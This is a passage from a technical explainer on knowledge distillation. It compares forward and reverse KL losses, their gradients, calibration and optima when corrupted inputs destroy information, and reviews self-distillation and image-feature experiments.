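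Zero-forcing also makes the reverse loss sensitive to very small teacher probabilities. If the teacher in the original fox picture gives truck a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, with the difference going to dog, the forward loss hardly changes, from 1.63 to 1.69. The reverse loss rises from 3.20 to 10.57, and its gradient on the truck logit rises from 0.94 to 2.42. A network's estimates are least dependable for such unlikely classes. Whether the teacher gives truck one in ten thousand or one in a million doesn't matter in practice, but it changes the reverse loss by 3.7. A language model has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at every position, so a few badly estimated ones can dominate a training step.

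### Answers that the student has dropped

The factor $q_k$ in the reverse gradient also makes the gradient on a class almost zero when the student gives that class almost no probability, however much probability the teacher gives it. Suppose heavy noise has reduced the student's probability for fox to 0.0001, and its full output is (0.0001, 0.1999, 0.80). The forward gradient on the fox logit is −0.70, while the reverse gradient is about −0.0012, nearly 600 times smaller. Lowering the truck logit raises the probabilities of fox and dog in the same proportion, so fox remains far less likely than dog. The student can recover under reverse KL, but only slowly at first.

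Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for a large difference in their experiments. They trained language models to refuse questions about certain people. A frozen teacher received an instruction to refuse, and the student, which started from the same weights, had to learn to refuse without it. The student wrote an answer, and the teacher scored every token. Some teachers provided a useful signal only at the first few tokens, because once the student's answer had begun to reveal a fact, the teacher tended to rate the continuation as likely. After brief extra training on refusals, the teachers provided a useful signal throughout the answer.

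The table shows how much the trained student's answers overlap with the facts it should no longer reveal, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

| Teacher's signal | Direction | Llama2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the answer | Forward | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Throughout the answer | Reverse | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| First few tokens only | Forward | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| First few tokens only | Reverse | 0.736 | 0.554 |

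The direction made no difference to this score when the signal was good, but reverse KL largely failed when it was poor. This is consistent with the vanishing gradient, since a student that is about to answer the question gives very little probability to the opening words of a refusal, but the experiment didn't measure those gradients. Even with forward KL, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.54 for general usefulness with the poor signal, compared with 0.63 when the teacher's signal lasted.

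### Confidence, calibration and variety

Reverse KL can push the top answer's probability too high even after it has reached the teacher's value. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, show this by splitting the loss in two. Let $m$ be the target class, $\tilde q_m = (q_m, 1-q_m)$ the student's division of probability between $m$ and everything else, and $\hat q$ its distribution over the other classes, rescaled to add up to one. With the same notation for the teacher,

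$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_m\,\|\,\tilde p_m) + (1 - q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)$$

Training can shrink the second term by matching the student's distribution over the other classes to the teacher's, as intended, or by raising $q_m$, which lowers the weight $1 - q_m$. The gradient of this term with respect to the target logit is $-q_m(1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)$, which is never positive, so gradient descent on this term never lowers the logit.

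Suppose the teacher gives fox, dog and truck probabilities of (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and the student gives (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The student's probability for fox already matches the teacher's, and the gradient of the forward KL on the fox logit is zero. The gradient of the reverse KL is −0.22, so descent raises fox above 0.70 to compensate for the error between dog and truck. Fox returns to 0.70 if the student later learns to tell dogs from trucks, but otherwise the student stays overconfident in fox.

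Luong and colleagues measured the effect in small language models trained to match larger ones. The student's average confidence in its predictions was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, the latter higher than the teacher's. The share of distinct word pairs in its text was 0.755 with forward KL and 0.600 with reverse KL. Another measure of variety, based on how much the outputs overlap, was nearly the same for both directions, so how much variety is lost depends on the measure. Reverse KL also produced text closer to the reference answers.

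Forward KL has the opposite bias, and Zucchet and Linderman derive its exact size. They measure uncertainty by the entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, which is zero when a model is certain of one answer and largest when all answers are equally likely. Consider a student at a minimum of the forward loss, and multiply all the weights of its last layer by a number very close to 1. Every logit changes in proportion to its own size. At a minimum this cannot change the loss to first order, so the average of $\sum_k z_k (q_k - p_k)$ over the training inputs is zero. Because $\log q_k$ differs from $z_k$ only by a constant for each input, $\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ and $\sum_k p_k \log q_k$ must also have the same average. In other words, the student's entropy equals its cross-entropy against the teacher. Writing averages over inputs as $\mathbb{E}$ gives

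$$\mathbb{E}[H(q)] = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)]$$

The student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining loss. For example, the constant student in the previous section output the average of the targets for a fox and a truck. Its entropy is 1.02 and the teacher's average entropy is 0.44, so the remaining loss is 0.58.

A student that predicts the teacher badly becomes correspondingly unsure, which is good for calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. This guarantee holds only on average over the training inputs and only relative to the teacher, so the student can be overconfident if the teacher is.

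No equivalent formula exists for reverse KL, which one can write as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i - H(q)$$

The first term is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's top answer. The second is smallest when the student is as uncertain as possible. The first term usually has the larger effect, but it hardly changes with the student's distribution when the teacher is very uncertain. Zucchet and Linderman tested this in a small simulated single-layer model that had to learn one distribution over 64 tokens for each of many contexts. Reverse KL made the student more certain than the teacher until the task became too hard, because there were too many contexts or the teacher's distributions were too spread out, and then made it less certain.

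In full language models, they saw only the usual effect. They trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems to match three larger Qwen3 models, using each KL direction on text written by either the student or the teacher. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination, though each combination had only one run. The KL direction had two to three times as large an effect as the source of the text.

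The bias matters more if the teacher is updated to follow the student. In an experiment on chemistry questions, Zucchet and Linderman used an averaged teacher whose input also included feedback on the task. This feedback made the teacher more certain than the student. Reverse KL then made the student more certain still, which made the next teacher more certain too, and the entropy fell uncontrollably. A frozen teacher prevents this loop, though reverse KL can still make its student overconfident.

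### Does the textbook picture apply to softmax outputs?

The usual illustration of mass-covering and zero-forcing is a student that must fit a single bell curve to a teacher's distribution with several peaks. Forward KL stretches the curve across all the peaks, and reverse KL puts it on one. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, object that the illustration doesn't apply to language models, because a language model outputs a list of separate probabilities, and softmax can give that list any shape, including one with as many peaks as the teacher's.

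They prove that both losses have the same solution. At a minimum of either loss, the gradient with respect to every logit must be zero. For forward KL, this means $q_k = p_k$. For reverse KL, the bracket must be zero for every class, so the ratios $q_k/p_k$ are all equal. The ratios must equal 1 because both distributions sum to one. In their simulations, both directions reproduced the teacher's distribution after 200 epochs, whatever its shape. *SelecTKD* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for reverse KL because the loss is strictly convex in the student's probabilities.

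Wu and colleagues conclude that the two tendencies "do not hold" when one language model learns from another, and that the directions differ only in which tokens the model learns first. Early in training, forward KL fitted the likely tokens better, while reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones better. They say this order matters in practice because training a language model usually stops after 10 or 20 epochs.

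The proof is correct, but it assumes that the student can set the logits for each input freely. A real network uses the same weights for every input, so improving its output on one may worsen its output on another. Convexity in the probabilities doesn't help, because training adjusts the weights rather than the probabilities directly.

In later work, Luong and colleagues note that, besides short training, a much smaller student or a very large vocabulary can prevent the student from matching the teacher. In their simulation with 1,000 classes, forward and reverse KL differed early in training but ended at similar solutions, as Wu and colleagues had found. With 50,000 classes, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, reverse KL still performed much better than forward KL after 300 epochs. They attribute this to the factor $q_k$, which restricts the larger updates to the few tokens to which the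 student assigns high probability.

This is compatible with the finding that reverse KL fits unlikely tokens first, though the two seem to conflict. Reverse KL quickly removes the student's excess probability from tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but then does little to get the remaining small probabilities in the right proportions.

In Zucchet and Linderman's simulated model, the number of contexts determined whether the student could match the teacher. With few contexts, both directions of the KL divergence gave almost the same entropy as the teacher's, but with more contexts the two directions gave different entropies. Zucchet and Linderman also show that when the student is already close to the teacher, the two gradients are equal to first order, so the direction affects neither the path of training nor where it ends.

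So both tendencies can appear with softmax outputs when the student cannot match the teacher or has not matched it yet. Wu and colleagues are right about a student that has matched the teacher.

The size of the network doesn't limit a student that starts as a copy of its teacher. Under a light blur, the student might output (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) where the teacher gives (0.70, 0.29, 0.01). The forward and reverse gradients are then nearly the same, at (−0.050, +0.040, +0.010) and (−0.054, +0.040, +0.014) respectively. Direction matters more under severe corruption, where the student starts far from the target and may never reach it because the corrupted input no longer contains enough information. The experiments above mostly use small students with large teachers, so their figures probably overstate the effect of direction for light corruptions.

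### Compromises between the two directions

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, instead of comparing them with each other:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because neither model's probability can be more than twice the average of the two. This limits the loss's sensitivity to tiny teacher probabilities. For the fox picture, the loss rises only from 0.40 to 0.43 when the teacher's probability for truck drops from one in a hundred to one in a million.

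It doesn't help an answer that the student has dropped. The gradient on the student's logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)}{\partial z_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_k\left[\log\frac{q_k}{m_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)\right]$$

which still contains the factor $q_k$. For the student that gives fox 0.0001, the gradient on fox is about −0.0004, even smaller than with reverse KL.

A generalised version of the loss has a weight that shifts it between forward and reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman found that the student's entropy changed gradually with this weight early in training. In the simulated model at convergence, the entropy dropped abruptly at a certain weight, so a weight tuned in short runs may behave differently in long ones. In their chemistry experiment, the default halfway weight kept the entropy stable.

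Clipping limits extreme ratios more directly, for example by replacing any log ratio above 5 with 5. The term for truck then becomes $5q_i$, which still shrinks as the student gives truck less probability, so training keeps lowering the wrong answer's probability without the enormous loss.

Computing the loss on only the most likely tokens also avoids the far tail and saves memory, but it has side effects that depend on how the remaining probability is handled. The engineer can rescale the selected probabilities to add up to one, or group all the other tokens into a single extra class. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, when the selected tokens were the student's most likely ones, using fewer of them raised the entropy with the extra class but made little difference with rescaling.

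Another compromise is to add forward and reverse KL. Luong and colleagues warn that the weights in such a sum may mean little, because every forward gradient lies between −1 and 1 while a reverse gradient has no limit. For the teacher that gives truck a probability of one in a million, the forward gradient on truck is 0.80 and the reverse gradient is 2.42, so with equal weights, most of the gradient comes from reverse KL. Wu and colleagues instead set the weights separately at each token position. They split the vocabulary into the most likely tokens, which together hold half of the teacher's probability, and the rest. They give forward KL more weight when the student's error is larger on the likely tokens, and reverse KL more weight when it is larger on the others.

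The other option is to change the distributions before comparing them. In distillation, engineers often divide all logits by a temperature $\tau$ above 1 before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. At $\tau = 3$, the teacher's probabilities (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) become about (0.50, 0.37, 0.12). If the student matches these softened probabilities exactly, it also matches the original ones.

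Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, show that at very high temperatures both gradients approach the same simple value. With logits centred on zero and $V$ classes, it is

$$\frac{z_k^{\text{student}} - z_k^{\text{teacher}}}{V\tau^2}$$

At very high temperatures, training matches the logits, and the direction of the KL divergence no longer matters. Moderate temperatures help forward KL more than reverse KL. The forward gradient is $(q_k - p_k)/\tau$ with softened probabilities, so the student learns more about the teacher's less likely answers. The reverse gradient still depends on differences between the original logits, and the temperature mainly changes its scale and the weights $q_k$.

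Both groups trained the smallest GPT-2 model to match the 1.5-billion-parameter version and tested it on the same three sets of instructions. The figures below are average ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with reference answers. Higher scores are better.

| Loss | Wu and colleagues, $\tau = 1$ | Luong and Chen, $\tau = 1$ | Luong and Chen, best $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 19.8 | 19.7 | 25.5 |
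| Reverse KL | 20.0 | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| Both, equal weight | 20.5 | 22.2 | 24.2 |
| Both, weights set per token | 21.7 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | – | 22.0 | 25.6 |

The groups report similar results for forward KL but disagree on most other comparisons. Wu and colleagues found almost no gap between the directions, while Luong and Chen found a gap of 3.5 points at the same temperature. The per-token weighting performed best in its inventors' experiments but worst in the later ones. Unreported differences in training may affect these results as much as the loss does. In Luong and Chen's runs, temperature mattered more than direction, and raising it reversed the ranking of forward and reverse KL. With larger models (a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT teacher and a 1.3-billion-parameter student), raising the temperature improved forward KL from 25.0 to 29.1 and reverse KL from 25.2 to 28.6.

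When training on corrupted inputs, a higher temperature helps only if the teacher's probabilities for unlikely answers are reliable, because it gives those probabilities more weight. Neither paper's experiments used corrupted inputs. The discussion of text generation below includes a direct comparison of the losses in a vision-language model.

Several other methods adjust the balance in a more targeted way:

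- *A fixed weight for the other answers.* Luong and colleagues replace the factor $1 - q_m$ in their split of the reverse loss with a constant. Raising the target's probability then no longer hides errors among the other classes. In Luong and Chen's comparison this method scored 25.2, compared with 23.2 for plain reverse KL.
- *A wider family of divergences.* Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ABKD*, use a divergence with two adjustable settings to balance how strongly each direction concentrates the student's probability. It scored 23.9 in the same comparison, without a raised temperature.
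- *Forward KL where the teacher is unsure.* *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds a forward term at tokens where the teacher's entropy is high, since those are the places where several answers are worth keeping.

*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) changes the target instead, using a mixture of the two models:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,p$$

The weight $\alpha$ is larger where the student is more uncertain, and a stop-gradient holds the mixture constant during each step. The method uses forward KL, so the gradient on each logit is $q_k - p_{\text{mix},k}$, which works out as $\alpha(q_k - p_k)$. In a single step, then, mixing the target has the same effect as multiplying the ordinary forward gradient by $\alpha$. (The paper also tests a geometric average of the two models, for which this is not true.)

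The purpose is to preserve what the student already knows when it learns from a stronger model, by leaving its confident predictions mostly unchanged. With corrupted inputs, however, the predictions that need correcting are often the confident ones. For on-policy training, the paper divides the student's entropy by its maximum possible value and squares the result to get $\alpha$. For the student that gives truck 0.80, $\alpha$ is about 0.34. If the noise made the student 98% sure of truck, with 1% each on fox and dog, $\alpha$ would be about 0.01, and the student would receive about a hundredth of the usual correction.

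## What the student can learn when the corruption destroys information

In the examples so far, each corrupted input had a single target, but a heavy blur can turn a picture of a fox and a picture of a dog into the same grey shape. The teacher receives the clean picture and makes a confident prediction, while the student's input doesn't show which picture it came from. The student has to give the same output for both, although the target is sometimes "fox" and sometimes "dog". A larger network or longer training can't remove this problem. The output with the lowest average loss depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

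### The best student under forward KL

Let $c$ be a clean input that could have produced the corrupted one, $w_c$ its probability given the corrupted input, and $p^{(c)}$ the frozen teacher's output on it. The weights $w_c$ add up to one. They reflect the training data, so a clean input has a large weight if it is common there and the corruption often turns it into this corrupted input. The student's average forward loss is

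$$L_F(q) = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{(c)}\,\|\,q)$$

Let $\bar p = \sum_c w_c\,p^{(c)}$ be the average of the teacher's outputs. The log ratio for each class splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p^{(c)}_i}{q_i} = \log\frac{p^{(c)}_i}{\bar p_i} + \log\frac{\bar p_i}{q_i}$$

The second part is the same for every clean input, so averaging it over the teacher's outputs is the same as averaging it under $\bar p$. This gives

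$$L_F(q) = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{(c)}\,\|\,\bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

Only the last term involves the student, and it is zero only when $q = \bar p$. The best student therefore outputs the average of the teacher's distributions, and the first term is the loss that remains. Averaged over all corrupted inputs, this remaining loss is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the clean input, which is how much the clean input would reduce uncertainty about the answer once the corrupted input is known. The answer here is drawn from the teacher's distribution, which may differ from the true distribution.

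### The best student under reverse KL

The average reverse loss is

$$L_R(q) = \sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{(c)}) = \sum_i q_i\log q_i - \sum_i q_i\sum_c w_c\log p^{(c)}_i$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. Geometric means of probabilities usually add up to less than one, so they need rescaling:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_c \left(p^{(c)}_i\right)^{w_c}, \qquad Z = \sum_i\prod_c \left(p^{(c)}_i\right)^{w_c}$$

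Replacing the inner sum with $\log g_i + \log Z$ gives

$$L_R(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g) - \log Z$$

The best student is now $g$, the normalised geometric mean, and the remaining loss is $-\log Z$. This loss is zero only if the teacher gives the same output for every compatible clean input. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives both optima and notes that the remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information only under forward KL.

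A network may also be too small to produce the best output for every input. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows that under forward KL the target is still $\bar p$, and the network gets as close to it as it can, because the student appears only in the term $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$. The same holds for reverse KL, with $g$ as the target.

### Two pictures with the same blur

Suppose the classes are fox, dog and wolf, and two equally likely clean pictures look identical once blurred. The teacher outputs probabilities of (0.900, 0.001, 0.099) for the first clean picture and (0.001, 0.900, 0.099) for the second.

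The average of the teacher's two distributions is about 0.45 for fox, 0.45 for dog and 0.10 for wolf. The geometric mean is 0.030 for fox and for dog, which each have probabilities of 0.900 and 0.001, and 0.099 for wolf, which has the same probability on both pictures. These sum to 0.159, so rescaling gives about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62. The reverse-KL student therefore answers "wolf", even though the teacher gives wolf a probability of only 0.099 on each picture. Zero-forcing has removed most of the probability from fox and dog because the teacher gives each of them only 0.001 on one of the pictures.

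The table gives the average losses in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Student's output (fox, dog, wolf) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Average: (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.62 | 2.44 |
| Geometric mean: (0.19, 0.19, 0.62) | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| Copy of the fox target: (0.900, 0.001, 0.099) | 3.06 | 3.06 |

In the previous section, reverse KL favoured a student that picked one of two peaks when a single target had both. Here each target has only one peak, so a student that picks one gets a very large loss whenever the other picture was the source.

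### What each student is good for

If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the forward-KL student is right about 45% of the time, which is the best any classifier can do with this blurred picture. The reverse-KL student is right about 10% of the time. The forward-KL student's probabilities also match how often each answer is correct, so a program can use them to detect that fox and dog are equally likely and request another picture.

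The reverse-KL student is only slightly more certain than the forward-KL student (its entropy is 0.92 rather than 0.95), but it puts most of its probability on the wrong class. It is also very sensitive to the teacher's smallest probabilities. If the teacher gave the excluded animal a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, with the difference going to wolf, the reverse-KL student would give wolf 0.98, while the forward-KL student would hardly change.

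The geometric mean is more useful when the shared answer is acceptable in both cases. Suppose the third option is a language model's reply "I can't tell" instead of "wolf". Reverse KL raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.62. Forward KL averages the teacher's answers, which leaves it at 0.10, so nine times out of ten the model names a fox or a dog, as confidently as the teacher would. If the teacher never expresses uncertainty, neither student learns to. This is a good reason to replace the target under severe corruption, as *AnchorPrompt* does with "CANNOT DETERMINE".

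*DemoPSD* (2026) deliberately uses a geometric mixture, but it combines the informed teacher's distribution with the student's own and doesn't corrupt any input. A token gets a high probability only if it is likely under both models, and the target stays sharper than an ordinary average. The drawback is that the student can suppress a correct answer by giving it a very low probability.

### Language models whose teacher sees a solution

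Most of the recent evidence on this information gap comes from on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher sees a worked solution that the student lacks. The same formulas apply, with the solution in place of the clean input. But the student's input is left intact in these experiments, so their results don't measure the effect of blur, noise or missing words.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the forward-KL result for this setting and adds that the best student's entropy is at least as high as the informed teacher's average entropy. To see how much the hidden solution matters, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni stopped Qwen3 models partway through mathematics problems and had each model continue its own attempt with or without the solution. The figures are the shares of continuations that reached the correct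 answer.

| Original attempt | Model | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1.7 billion parameters | 37% | 77% |
| Failed | 4 billion parameters | 50% | 67% |
| Correct | 1.7 billion parameters | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | 4 billion parameters | 97% | 99% |

The teacher's advantage was mostly on failed attempts, where it relied on information that the student didn't have. About 70% of the training attempts never reached a correct answer. Hossain and colleagues therefore trained only on successful attempts, and gave the teacher another of the model's own attempts instead of the solution. This raised the average score on three competitions by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points for the ordinary method.

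The comparison depends on the training budget. When the ordinary method had larger batches and up to twice as many steps, its gain for the largest model was about 2.2 points. The new method also generated far more text to find enough correct attempts. The theorem describes the training only loosely, because the experiments capped each token's contribution to the loss. The cap removed at least 94% of the positive contributions, which raise the probability of tokens the teacher prefers. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) also found that changing the student attempts, with the reference solutions unchanged, could turn a gain into a drop.

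#### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues prove that an informed teacher can succeed every time and still leave the student unchanged. In their example, a correct answer is a string of identical bits. The student picks each bit by a fair coin toss, so with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and repeats its last bit at every position, which always gives a correct string.

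To the student, that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the earlier bits were, so the average target at every position is (0.5, 0.5). The student already outputs this, so the loss stays at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and training changes nothing. The student could solve the task by repeating its own first bit, but it can't learn this from the averaged targets.

The loss at the start of training is the sum of the conditional mutual information and the divergence between the averaged target and the student's current output. Training can reduce only the divergence. A student that already gives the averaged target, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), for the blurred picture has nothing left to learn from that picture, even though its loss is 0.62.

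The experiments in *PAST* are consistent with this. On three competitions, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the student's complete attempts raised the average only to 43.4%. It reached 48.4% when Feng and colleagues also trained the teacher, partly to stay close to what the student could do without the hint. A single run with a 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.8 points.

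#### Training past the best student

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen once the student is close to the averaged target. The teacher–student divergence fell briefly and then stayed near its initial level. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, and the student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" it had never been given. The divergence fell steadily when a separate teacher received the same input as the student.

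Yang and colleagues argue that the gradients balance only on average. In the blurred-picture example, the best forward-KL student gets a gradient of −0.45 on the fox logit when the source is the fox and +0.45 when it is the dog. Each update still moves the weights, and they argue that these movements gradually lead the network to associate particular problems with their hidden solutions. This is plausible, but in their formula the teacher has the student's current weights, and keeping the two synchronised can destabilise training by itself.

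The loss that remains can be harmless. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a hint that only determines which of two equally good wordings the teacher uses. The student can't predict the wording, so the loss stays above zero, but both answers are correct.

Their experiments also show that an informed teacher's token probabilities are sometimes a poor guide to correctness. They scored attempts by comparing a model's token probabilities given a helpful explanation with those given a misleading one. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this score separated correct from incorrect attempts no better than chance. Reinforcement learning reached 64% accuracy without the score and 24% to 34% with it, across five ways of adding it. In a similar biology experiment, the teacher's scores tracked correctness, and self-distillation improved accuracy by 27% to 28%.

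### Suppressed uncertainty

A teacher model given the solution should rarely produce words such as "wait" or "perhaps". *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* measured this by counting ten words that usually signal doubt, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 mathematics problems that it often got wrong.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
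|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The confident style reduced accuracy when the model had to solve problems without seeing a solution. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without a solution lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to only 51.0%, while fine-tuning on 800 written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. On-policy self-distillation with a frozen, fully informed teacher also reduced accuracy on AIME 2024, by about 40%.

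To test whether the missing doubt was a cause, the researchers penalised the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports the idea that the missing doubt was a cause, but the ten words include "check" and "alternatively", so the penalty may also have discouraged the model from checking its work. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar drops in accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers without expressions of doubt. Two models' scores on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, or by about two and four problems.

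Suppressing doubt doesn't always reduce accuracy. On chemistry questions, self-distillation made the answers shorter and more accurate. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* attributes the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of tasks. The chemistry data has six types of question, which appear in both training and testing, while the mathematics tests use unfamiliar problems. When the researchers trained the student on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, it quickly did well on them, but its accuracy on new ones fell.

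The drop in uncertainty is consistent with the theorem that the best forward-KL student is at least as uncertain as its teacher. The theorem compares the student with the informed teacher, and a student can become more certain during training while remaining less certain than that teacher. Here, the student's average entropy per token fell from 0.378 to 0.248, still above the original model's 0.218 when given the solution. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because these experiments used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With a capped forward KL, Hossain and colleagues saw the student's entropy rise during ordinary self-distillation.

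The KL direction doesn't always determine whether training improves the model. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the teacher was given grading criteria, and training with either direction improved on the original model. The choice mattered mainly on tasks outside the training domain.

### How severe a corruption should be

The same formulas apply to hints and corrupted inputs, but the size of the harm may differ. Robert and Qader argue that a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. A clean picture may therefore be less risky than a worked solution, because it provides evidence for the answer without stating it. Information that the student can infer causes no conflict. In the refusal experiments of Pang and colleagues, for instance, only the teacher saw the instruction, but the student could infer when to refuse from the names in the questions.

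A blur can likewise remove the fine detail of a fox's coat without creating a conflict, as long as the teacher gives the same answer for every clean picture that fits the blurred one. Corruption creates a conflict only when it removes information needed to determine the teacher's answer. The table shows how the best students change as the blurred picture provides less evidence about which of the two clean pictures it came from.

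| Chance that the source was the fox | Best forward-KL student | Remaining loss | Best reverse-KL student | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (0.90, 0.00, 0.10) | 0 | (0.90, 0.00, 0.10) | 0 |
| 95% | (0.86, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.17 | (0.86, 0.00, 0.13) | 0.30 |
| 80% | (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) | 0.44 | (0.69, 0.01, 0.30) | 1.10 |
| 50% | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.62 | (0.19, 0.19, 0.62) | 1.84 |

When the picture still clearly indicates one animal, both students give the same answer, though the reverse-KL student already underestimates the chance of a dog. Its answer switches to "wolf" when the chance of a fox is between about 32% and 68%. A sensible default is therefore to keep most training corruptions mild enough that the answer is still recoverable. If the student will be used on more corrupted inputs, forward KL is the safer choice for a classifier. A model that generates text may need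 a different target that expresses the uncertainty.

Even with forward KL, severe corruptions have drawbacks. They take up training time, and their gradients still point in different directions after the student has learned all it can. The student also relies on the proportions in the training data. If foxes are nine times as common as dogs there, the best student gives the ambiguous shape (0.81, 0.09, 0.10), which would be badly wrong in a place where dogs are more common.

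An engineer can look for the limit by plotting the consistency loss on held-out inputs against the severity of the corruption. If the loss stops falling at high severity, the information may be gone, or the network may only be too small or need more training. Lost information is the more likely explanation if a larger network trained for longer stops at the same level. The training loss can be misleading because each corrupted picture in a finite training set comes from one particular original, so a large network can memorise the pairs and push its training loss below the limit without improving on new pictures.

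## Images with noise, blur and adversarial changes

The experiments by Alexis and colleagues, mentioned earlier, come close to the purest form of the method, with a frozen teacher, a student that starts as a copy of it, and no labels.

### Matching the features of a clean image

Both networks start as DINO, an image network whose developers trained it without labels. DINO is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and computes one vector for each patch (a patch token) and one for the whole picture (the class token). A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches. DINO has no list of classes to assign probabilities to, so the student learns to match the teacher's vectors. It also learns to match the teacher's attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the class token. The three losses are

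$$L_{\text{cls}} = \|h_S^{\text{cls}} - h_T^{\text{cls}}\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\|h_S^i - h_T^i\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(A_T^k/\tau)\,\big\|\,\sigma(A_S^k/\tau)\big)$$

$S$ and $T$ are the student and teacher, $h^{\text{cls}}$ is the class token, and $h^i$ is the token of patch $i$ out of $P$. $A^k$ contains the attention weights from head $k$ of the $K$ attention heads in the last layer, $\sigma$ is softmax, and the temperature $\tau$ is 2. Training minimises $L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{patch}} + 50\,L_{\text{attn}}$.

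The squared distances have a simple best solution when several clean pictures fit the same corrupted one. Let $w_c$ be the probability of clean picture $c$ given the corrupted picture, as in the previous section, $h^{(c)}$ the teacher's vector for it, and $\bar h$ the weighted average of these vectors. Then

$$\sum_c w_c\,\|h - h^{(c)}\|^2 = \|h - \bar h\|^2 + \sum_c w_c\,\|h^{(c)} - \bar h\|^2$$

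Only the first term on the right depends on the student's vector $h$, so the best student outputs the average. If images of a fox and a dog become identical when blurred, the best student's vector for the blurred image lies between the teacher's vectors for the two originals.

The attention loss seems to do little. With 90% of the pixels missing, the class-token loss alone gave 81.21% accuracy, adding the patch loss gave 81.85%, and adding the attention loss as well gave 81.94%. As written, the attention loss formula applies softmax to attention weights that already add up to one. After division by 2, these weights lie between 0 and 0.5, so softmax can give one patch at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the weight of another. The two distributions are then nearly uniform and close to each other, which may be why this loss needed a weight of 50.

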